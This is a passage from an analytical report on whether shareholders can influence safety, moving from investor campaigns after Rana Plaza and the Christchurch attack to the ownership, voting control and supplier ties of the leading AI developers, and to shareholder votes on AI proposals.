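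The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), an American coalition of religious and other investors, organised shareholder support for the Accord. In a letter urging companies to sign, ICCR (2013) spoke for more than 200 organisations with $3.1 trillion in assets. It was easy to check whether a brand had signed.

The Accord came to cover more than 1,600 factories with about two million workers. By 2021, its engineers had inspected factories about 38,000 times and found more than 120,000 fire, electrical and structural hazards, or about 75 per factory. Factories had fixed over 90% of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. Unions also used their right to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a claim that it had not done enough to get its suppliers' factories repaired.

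### How much investors added in Bangladesh

Investors did not design the Accord. Unions and labour groups had negotiated an earlier version with two companies in 2012, before the collapse. Large brands such as H&M and Inditex had agreed to the Accord by 13 May 2013, when the investor coalition had barely formed. Other early signatories, including C&A, Aldi and Lidl, were private companies with no outside shareholders to persuade them. In a 2018 statement, ICCR attributed the Accord's success to unions, brands, factories and the International Labour Organization.

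Investors contributed mainly by pressing companies that had not joined. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Casualties in Bangladesh Garment Factory* lists 21 such companies, including Nike and Ralph Lauren, that investors were still urging to sign after a later factory fire. Because so many large listed companies were holding out, shareholder pressure seems to have been weak compared with what had persuaded the first signatories.

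Investors may have had more influence when the first agreement was due to expire. At one point, only a quarter of the roughly 220 original signatories had joined its 2018 successor, according to Just Style, a trade publication. ICCR wrote to the 160 companies that had not yet signed, and about 190 brands eventually joined. The timing is consistent with the letters having had an effect, but unions and campaigners were pressing the same companies, and some brands may have waited until the old agreement was closer to expiring.

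The Bangladeshi courts then threatened the Accord's right to operate in the country. In ICCR's *On 6th anniversary of Rana Plaza collapse investors call for an agreement* (2019), 190 investors asked the government and the manufacturers' association to let it continue. Investors had little influence over either. In 2020, a Bangladeshi body run jointly by manufacturers, brands and unions took over the inspections. The inspections continued, but factory owners gained a say in how they were supervised.

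The binding agreement between brands and unions has nevertheless survived. More than 100 brands have signed the current version for Bangladesh, according to the International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, and in February 2026 the parties agreed to renew a similar one for Pakistan. Each version expires, so brands must sign again to stay bound.

An investor quoted by ICCR in 2021 said the Accord succeeded largely because it was legally binding. This is plausible, though the evidence is not decisive. A rival scheme set up by Walmart, Gap and other mostly American companies gave unions no power to enforce its terms, yet it also reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of the required repairs by 2018. Both schemes sent engineers into factories and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. Factory owners may have cared more about losing orders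 than about whether a brand's promises were legally binding. The unions' right to arbitration was probably more useful for holding brands to their commitments after the publicity faded.

### The Christchurch investors and the social media companies

On 15 March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, and copies also spread on Twitter and Alphabet's YouTube.

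Within days, five public investors with more than NZ$90 billion in assets announced that they would press the three companies to act, according to NZ Super Fund, the New Zealand sovereign wealth fund that led the group. The coalition grew to 105 investors with about NZ$13.5 trillion, according to the fund's *Collaborative engagement with social media concludes*.

The investors' only demand was that the companies strengthen their controls against the livestreaming and spread of objectionable content. The wording was much looser than the Accord's. It set no limit on how long a video could stay online and did not require the companies to let outsiders test their systems. A company could therefore hire more moderators and say it had complied, and the investors had no agreed measure with which to dispute this.

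A year after the attack, NZ Super Fund (2020) published an open letter to the companies' boards. By then the investors were publicly dissatisfied with the response. When they closed the campaign in late 2021, they said all three companies had strengthened their controls. The most specific concession they claimed was from Facebook, which had changed the charter of its board's audit and risk committee so that the committee would oversee the spread of content that broke Facebook's rules, aiming to prevent it as well as limit the damage.

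Governments were demanding much the same thing. Two months after the attack, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist content, and the companies joined it. Facebook announced tighter rules on who could use its livestreaming service at about the same time. Investors supported the Call and promised to monitor the companies' commitments, but the government pressure makes it hard to credit investors with the changes.

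An article in the NZ Herald said that the video was still circulating and that the effect of the companies' efforts was hard to judge. It argued that only a threat to sell shares would get the boards' attention. Such a threat might not have worked, since other investors were eager to buy the shares, but without it the coalition had little leverage except bad publicity.

### What founder control prevented

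Investors could not credibly threaten to remove directors at Facebook or Alphabet because both companies have multi-class shares. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, still has 60.6% of the votes at its parent company, Meta, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. If he opposes a shareholder proposal, it can win at most

$$100\% - 60.6\% = 39.4\%$$

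of all the votes, even if every other shareholder supports it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can also defeat any proposal between them. The investors knew this when they began. In their closing account, NZ Super Fund (2021) lists "heavily skewed voting control" among the concerns they already had about the companies.

Founder control only partly explains the investors' modest results. Twitter had only one class of shares, yet the investors did not claim a larger concession there than at Facebook. They made their clearest gain at Facebook, where Zuckerberg held most of the votes and could have refused. A founder in that position can still make changes that cost little or protect the company's reputation, but investors cannot force changes he opposes.

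The funds lost their shares in Twitter, and any influence that came with them, when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and took it private. Another attack had already tested the industry's controls that May, when a gunman in Buffalo, New York, livestreamed a racist mass shooting on Twitch, which Amazon owns. Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes, but copies spread on other sites, including Facebook and Twitter.

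### Which conditions seem to matter

| | Boeing | Rana Plaza | Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | Two public pension funds | Unions, with investors in support | New Zealand's public investors |
| Specific demand | Yes, named changes to the board | Yes, sign the Accord | No measurable target |
| Binding commitment | Yes, for four to five years | Yes, with several renewals | No |
| Outside inspection | None under the settlement | Independent engineers in each factory | None of the companies' systems |
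| Legal force | Court order | Arbitration | None |
| Result | Directors hear more about safety, but serious defects persisted | Factories repaired most known hazards | Stronger controls, with unclear effects |

Specific demands from investors seem to help even when the law doesn't require companies to comply. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, investors got many mining companies to publish details of their dams by asking exact questions, though publishing information costs much less than repairing a dam.

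The court order at Boeing was legally binding, but it covered how directors supervised safety and left the results to the company, so it was not enough to make the factories safe. In Bangladesh, outside engineers checked the factories for hazards. They could see whether a factory had installed a fire door, and brands could stop ordering from it if it had not. This combination of inspection and a penalty for failure most clearly distinguishes Bangladesh, the most successful case, from Boeing and Christchurch.

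The type of hazard may explain some of that difference. A repaired fire door usually stays repaired, whereas people who want to spread a violent video look for ways around each new control. Four well-known cases are also too few to separate the effects of inspection, law and public pressure.

Investors played the smallest part in the response to Rana Plaza, which had the best results, and the largest part in the Boeing suit, which mainly changed what information directors received. Investors therefore seem more useful as supporters of an enforceable agreement than as a substitute for one. Public funds, religious investors and unions led these efforts, and none of the Big Three did. Investors did not need to keep all their shares throughout, since New York's fund sold about a quarter of its Boeing shares between late 2018 and the settlement.

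The Boeing suit showed that investors with very few votes can force a board to answer for its decisions. This matters most where a founder controls the votes. According to Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, Meta's shareholders went to court in October 2026 to stop a plan to issue shares with no votes. They could not have voted the plan down because Zuckerberg controlled the votes.

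## Who owns and controls the leading AI developers

Zuckerberg's control of Meta is typical of the companies building the most capable American AI systems. At the five developers in the table, founders or a body with a public mission can normally choose every director, even if the other shareholders object. The table shows ownership and control as of December 2026. An economic stake is a share of the company's value and profits, which can differ greatly from a share of the votes.

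| Developer | Largest known economic stakes | Control of the shareholder vote | Who picks the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven founders about 13% | Founders' single share 50.1%, all ordinary shares 49.9% | Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of seven, founders can pick the other three |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% and OpenAI Foundation about 26% (both in October 2025), SoftBank about 13% | OpenAI Foundation, for the election of directors | OpenAI Foundation |
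| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk 42% to 50% before the listing | Musk about 82% | Musk |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Outside investors hold most of the shares | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, more than half between them | Page and Brin |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg about 61% | Zuckerberg |

### How founders keep a majority of the votes

At Meta and SpaceX, some shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is

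$$v = \frac{10s}{10s + (1 - s)}$$

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only a little over one eleventh of the company, or 9.1%, to win every vote. By the same calculation, Zuckerberg's 60.6% of the votes corresponds to about 13% of Meta's shares. Alphabet's founders need even less, because Alphabet has also issued many shares with no vote.

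SpaceX listed in June 2026 at about $1.77 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Musk had 85.1% of the votes when the company filed its plans in May, and Fortune (2026) reported that he would keep about 82.4% after the offering. His economic stake is less certain. Fund overseers put it at 42% in a letter that Fortune (2026) described in May. But investingLive (2026) reported that the filing showed him holding 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares. Those holdings produce 85.1% of the votes only if SpaceX had about 0.86 ten-vote shares for every one-vote share, in which case Musk would own about half the company.

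According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk's ten-vote shares let him elect a majority of the board, and his majority of all votes lets him elect the remaining directors. Only holders of ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, so he cannot be removed from those posts without his own vote.

Nasdaq excuses "controlled companies" like SpaceX from some governance rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Guo and Wang linked that requirement to fewer injuries, though a second study found the opposite. Anthropic is also a controlled company.

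Large investors objected to the SpaceX arrangement before the listing. The Council of Institutional Investors told the company that buyers of its ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" (CII 2026). It also pointed to a bylaw on arbitration and where shareholders may sue. The bylaw could keep disputes out of court, where the pension funds that sued Boeing had considerable power despite holding few votes.

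Investors bought the shares anyway, and have accepted similar terms elsewhere. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. A fund that refuses to buy shares with weaker voting rights may therefore have to explain poor returns to its clients.

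### Anthropic's founders, trust and shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering consisted of 1.127 billion shares, about 8% of the company's stock, at $83 each. Anthropic sold most of them, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). At the same time, seven technology companies bought non-voting shares for about $26 billion, which brought the total value of shares sold to $119.5 billion.

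The company has five classes of stock, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
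| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Class F share can decide all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. Anthropic warned investors that the votes of Class A holders would not normally change any result. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share copies the split among the Class A votes, and outside shareholders could decide the result. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

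The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. If all seven did so, their combined economic stake would fall from about 13% to about 2.5%, but they would still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body of trustees, without shares in the profits, that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. It elects four of the seven, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The Trust has room for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four in office in October 2026 were:

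- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

None of them represents an investor. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

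The Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but its directors did not hold a majority for part of 2026. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, but that the Trust would run the company once enough founders had left.

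Outside investors lost influence over the board when Anthropic listed. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Under the new structure, outside investors can elect a director only if the founders support the choice or disagree among themselves.

### OpenAI's foundation and its investors

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI announced at the time that Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion.

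Both percentages are probably lower now. Parameter (2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 26.79% and multiplies it by OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion to get $228 billion. But 26.79% looks like the stake from October 2025, before OpenAI raised $122 billion by issuing new shares. If Microsoft bought none of those, its stake would have fallen to

$$26.79\% \times \left(1 - \frac{122}{852}\right) \approx 23\%$$

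which would be worth about $196 billion. The same calculation would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%, although the Foundation also has rights to more shares.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has become the third large shareholder in OpenAI. It invested another $30 billion in three equal instalments in April, July and October 2026. That brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Sina's report on SoftBank's results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Neither SoftBank nor Microsoft can elect a director against the OpenAI Foundation's wishes.

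The Foundation has a power over safety that few shareholders have. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee doesn't block a release, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who would have the final say over a dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker.

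Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a great deal of money at stake. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares, roughly 340 times what it gave away in grants in 2025. A disaster could cost it even more, so it also has a financial reason to be careful.

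Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap by having Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sit only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

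Legal control over directors may also matter less in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed for his reinstatement, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors had no right to overrule the board, but the company depended on their money and its staff. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety.

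OpenAI is still private. In June 2026 it said it had confidentially submitted the paperwork for a listing but had not decided when to proceed. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a good price. The Foundation's powers could therefore change before ordinary investors can buy shares.

### Where the patient institutions are

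Sovereign wealth funds have invested directly in Anthropic. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and helped lead a $65 billion round in May. Anthropic (2026) also named Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, as participants in the May round. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Qatar's sovereign fund is also a shareholder.

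Anthropic did not announce how much each fund received, but the size of the rounds sets a limit. The February round valued the company at $380 billion, so all its investors together bought less than 8%. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and $15 billion of the money came from large cloud companies. The other investors together received

$$\frac{65 - 15}{965} \approx 5.2\%$$

of the company. Anthropic named about 30 of them, which makes the average less than 0.2% each. GIC probably received more than the average as one of the leaders, but nothing close to the stakes of Amazon and Google.

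The May investors also invest in very different ways. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish manager known for holding shares for many years, invested alongside the trading firm Jane Street and several hedge funds. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which run mutual funds that savers can withdraw from at any time, also took part. The announcement mentions no board seat for any of these investors.

Public pension funds often own young technology companies through venture capital funds. A pension fund that owns 5% of a venture fund, which in turn owns 1% of a developer, has an indirect stake of 0.05%. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, that stake is worth $500 million, but the venture fund's manager normally votes the shares and speaks to the company. After the developer goes public, the manager usually sells the shares or hands them to the fund's investors. The pension fund may therefore end up with cash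 and no stake, or with shares it can vote directly for the first time.

Index managers hold AI developers mainly through Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Suppose one of the Big Three owns 8% of both Amazon and Alphabet. Through their stakes in Anthropic, it has an indirect interest of

$$8\% \times (14.6\% + 13.4\%) \approx 2.2\%$$

The indirect stake that index funds hold in Anthropic through Amazon and Google is more than ten times the average stake bought in the May round. It carries no votes at Anthropic because Amazon's and Google's shares there are non-voting. Index funds have ordinary votes at Amazon and Microsoft, which have no special class of founder shares with ten votes each. Their votes therefore count for more at the companies that finance Anthropic and OpenAI than at the developers themselves.

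### Owners who are also suppliers

At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon also holds notes it could exchange for more shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a contractual cap limits the exchange.

Google and Amazon also earn money from Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Together, these commitments equal about three quarters of the value of the two companies' Anthropic shares at the listing.

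Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through their marketplaces. Customers who bought it there provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and also sell their own AI models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could not easily foresee or reduce the resulting conflicts of interest.

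The seven companies that bought non-voting shares at the listing were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Some of the purchases were closely linked to that business, according to Zinner. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counted towards that sum. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it.

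These contracts may give suppliers more influence than votes would. They set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft is similar. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's three largest known holders are the non-profit that controls it, Microsoft, which is a major supplier, and SoftBank, which is a financial investor.

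### Holding for years without wanting caution

Many of these suppliers are patient owners by the usual measures. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon has owned part of Anthropic since 2023. Both have kept their stakes for much longer than the 15 months that Gaspar and colleagues found typical of institutional investors. But a supplier's financial interest in a precaution can differ from an equally patient pension fund's.

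Suppose a pause in training would avoid a serious accident, raising a developer's expected value by $10 billion, but would also cut its purchases of computing power by $8 billion. A pension fund with 15% of the shares would gain $1.5 billion. A supplier with the same stake would gain the same amount on its shares but, at a profit margin of 30%, lose $2.4 billion in profit from sales, leaving it $0.9 billion worse off.

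Anthropic is bound by contract to pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their computers, so they would still be paid during a short pause. Anthropic would be paying for idle machines, which gives it a reason not to pause. A supplier could also profit from precautions that use more computing power, such as running a second model to monitor the first. Google might gain if caution slowed Anthropic, because Anthropic would then be a weaker rival to Google's own models.

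Sovereign funds have no such sales to protect, but their long investment horizons don't show what they want either. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry could hold shares for 30 years and still prefer developers to move quickly.

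## Whether long-horizon owners could make AI developers safer

Founders, suppliers and governments may have reasons to push an AI developer to move quickly. A pension fund with small stakes across almost the whole economy has less to gain from one developer's success and more to lose if the technology damages the rest of the economy.

### What a delay is worth to a diversified fund

Take a fund with $1 trillion, of which $10 billion is in one developer. The developer could hold back a new model for more safety work, but the delay would cut the value of its shares by 10%, costing the fund $1 billion. Releasing the model early might cause a disaster, such as a long failure of payment systems, that takes 20% off the fund's whole portfolio. That would cost the fund $200 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by

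$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$200\text{ billion}} = 0.5\text{ percentage points}$$

An investor who owned only the developer's shares would give up 10% of its money by accepting the delay. Even if the disaster made those shares worthless, the delay would have to lower the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points for the investor to break even.

The delay costs patient investors less. If a developer earns all its future profits a year later than planned, its shares are worth about 9% less to an investor who discounts those profits at 10% a year, and about 4% less to one who discounts them at 4%. For the second investor, the delay breaks even at about 0.2 percentage points. These figures assume that rivals don't take the developer's customers during that year.

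However, a diversified fund owns the rest of the AI industry too. Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, according to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026). A $1 trillion fund that follows the index therefore has about $200 billion in them. If every developer paused and these shares fell by 10%, the fund would lose $20 billion. To make up for that loss, the pause would have to lower the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points.

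If only one developer paused, its rivals would win some of its customers and the fund would recover part of its $1 billion. But those rivals could then cause the same disaster, so the pause might achieve little. A delay at all the developers might achieve more, but it would cost the fund 20 times as much.

Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened, so a fund's staff could defend almost any estimate. The argument is much more robust for cheap precautions, which a diversified owner can support without a precise forecast. If outside tests cost a developer worth $1 trillion an extra $50 million, the fund's 1% share of the bill is $500,000, and the tests break even if they lower the probability of the disaster by 1 in 400,000.

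### Conditions on new money

An investor who can't outvote the founders may have more influence when buying shares than when voting them. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, and buyers paid $119.5 billion for Anthropic shares in November, most of which went to the company. Before paying, the investors could have asked for independent audits or a board seat for a safety expert.

Investors can influence a developer by refusing to buy only if money is short. Suppose a developer wants $100 billion and investors offer $150 billion. If funds that had offered $30 billion withdrew, the developer would still raise everything it wanted. If investors had offered only $110 billion, the same withdrawal would leave it $20 billion short, and it would have to cut the price or accept the funds' conditions. Investors therefore have the least influence in a boom, when developers are probably expanding fastest.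 Suppliers such as Nvidia and Google can also fill a gap, because they have their own reasons to buy.

Anthropic's listing was an early test of whether long-horizon owners could make AI developers safer. On 21 October, SOC Investment Group, which has ties to American unions, wrote to three of the banks selling the shares, asking them to postpone the sale. On 10 November, it urged prospective investors to be cautious. It was mainly concerned about governance and returns, although its *Artificial Intelligence* also mentions the "perhaps existential" risks that developers acknowledge.

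On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in a statement disputing Anthropic's reputation for safety. They accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). No large buyer of the shares appears to have publicly made its purchase conditional on safety terms.

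### Votes, rivals and disagreement among owners

Most shareholders cannot remove an AI developer's directors, because founders or a body bound to the company's mission choose them. But investors without decisive votes have had some success. Facebook changed a committee's charter after the Christchurch attack, although its founder could have refused. Two pension funds with little more than 0.2% of Boeing's shares won a settlement in court. Section 367 of Delaware's company law lets investors with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against its public purpose.

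Investors may have more influence through the cloud companies, whose marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Outside shareholders have real votes at Amazon and Microsoft, and could ask both to sell only models that have passed an independent test, much as clothing brands stopped ordering from factories that refused repairs. But the cloud companies earn fees on these sales, so they would lose money by refusing a popular model.

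Competition is a harder problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help "buy time" for safety work. According to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), the signatories blamed competition between companies and countries for hindering safety measures. They appealed to the government, which can bind every American developer, rather than to shareholders. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI moved to slow AI progress. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare agreement but adds that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

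Large investors own shares in several competing AI developers and could make the same request of each, so none of them would fall behind the others by agreeing. This is the best way for universal owners to address competition between developers, but it also carries the most legal risk in the US. Texas and other states accuse BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using their stakes in competing coal companies to cut output. If the same managers jointly asked developers to release fewer models, a court could view that as a similar scheme. Asking every developer to accept an independent audit is legally safer because it doesn't directly limit what anyone sells. Neither request would affect developers whose shares these investors don't own.

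Owners also disagree about what they want. Caldecott lists 15 questions on which reasonable investors might differ, including whether developers should slow down. A "safety first" investor worries about catastrophe and loss of control, while a "security first" investor worries that a rival power will gain a decisive lead. A state fund may well belong to the second group, so two equally patient funds could give a developer opposite advice. The list also includes independent audit, so even a modest joint request might not win general support.

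Investors who want safer AI developers have no measure comparable to tonnes of pollution or injuries per 100 workers. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, write that there is no common language, disclosure framework or set of comparable indicators for judging whether an AI company is trustworthy. Without these, an investor can't easily tell a careful developer from one that only presents itself as careful. Investors also lacked such a measure for tailings dams in 2019, but they made progress by asking every company the same factual questions.

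### How shareholders have voted on AI

Votes on shareholder proposals show what investors have been willing to support in public. The table gives results for ten AI-related proposals or pairs of proposals. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without founder-class votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
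| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Explain how it will meet climate goals despite AI's energy use | 8.2% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee oversee AI | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Assess the effect of AI-driven advertising on human rights | 14.3% | – | – |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
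| Meta | Data protection and AI chatbots | – | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta | Explain how it will meet climate goals despite AI's energy use | – | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Amazon | Explain how it will meet climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% | No founder class |
| Microsoft | Report on whether its checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | Vote due on 8 December | No founder class |

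The last column estimates how other shareholders voted at the two founder-controlled companies. For Alphabet, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that every ten-vote share opposed the shareholder proposals. About 1.51 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast supported the proposal on AI data. Removing the 8.36 billion votes attached to the ten-vote shares gives

$$\frac{1.51}{12.37 - 8.36} \approx 38\%$$

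If some of those shares supported the proposal or did not vote, the true figure would be lower. For Meta, corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* excludes only Mark Zuckerberg's shares.

Founder control does not explain why these AI proposals failed. None would have passed even if the founders' votes had been excluded, and Amazon's shareholders rejected theirs although Amazon has no special founder shares with extra votes. At the same meetings, an estimated 96% of non-founder votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta supported equal votes for all shares. Outside investors want more power over these companies, but most did not vote for changes on AI.

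Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is also falling. It averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Some requests were easy to refuse, such as a proposal for a worker-oriented council on AI at Amazon, which got 0.001%. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

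Boards usually reply that they already do what a shareholder proposal asks. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all said they disclosed enough about climate. Alphabet opposed giving its audit committee oversight of AI, partly because it had set up a separate risk committee in October 2025. It may have done so in response to investors' concerns, but the committee met only once that year.

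Outside investors have supported a few similar requests in larger numbers. At Palantir, a data analysis company, 56% of investors other than insiders voted for an assessment of its effect on human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The Microsoft proposal had 56 sponsors in 2026, down from 60 in 2025, but together they held more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million, which is still a tiny part of the company. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counted 18 AI proposals across the market in 2025, five of which won more than 30% of the votes cast by independent shareholders.

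None of the requests in the table was about how a company would keep control of a very capable model or stop one from helping to build a weapon. The most popular AI request at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 was about data and came from a conservative campaign group. It covered risks to "public welfare", but only from unethical or improper use of outside data, according to the wording in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a well-written proposal about catastrophic risk.

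Long-horizon owners may not get many chances to vote on shareholder proposals. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026, after the SEC's staff had stepped back from reviewing exclusions, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Across the US market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 even if the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

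In the next round of shareholder proposals, announced on 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group asks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle how much revenue their AI products earn and how much revenue they need for a competitive return. The answers might persuade investors that the companies are building too fast. But they might also give managers a public revenue target, and Caskey and Ozel linked profit targets to higher injury rates.

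### What large investors say they expect

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's state fund, has published some of the most detailed expectations of companies on AI. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that AI brings "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and to people affected by them. The fund expects boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to look beyond ordinary business risks, take extra care with high-risk systems and use independent assessments and audits. Legal & General, a large British manager, asks for much the same.

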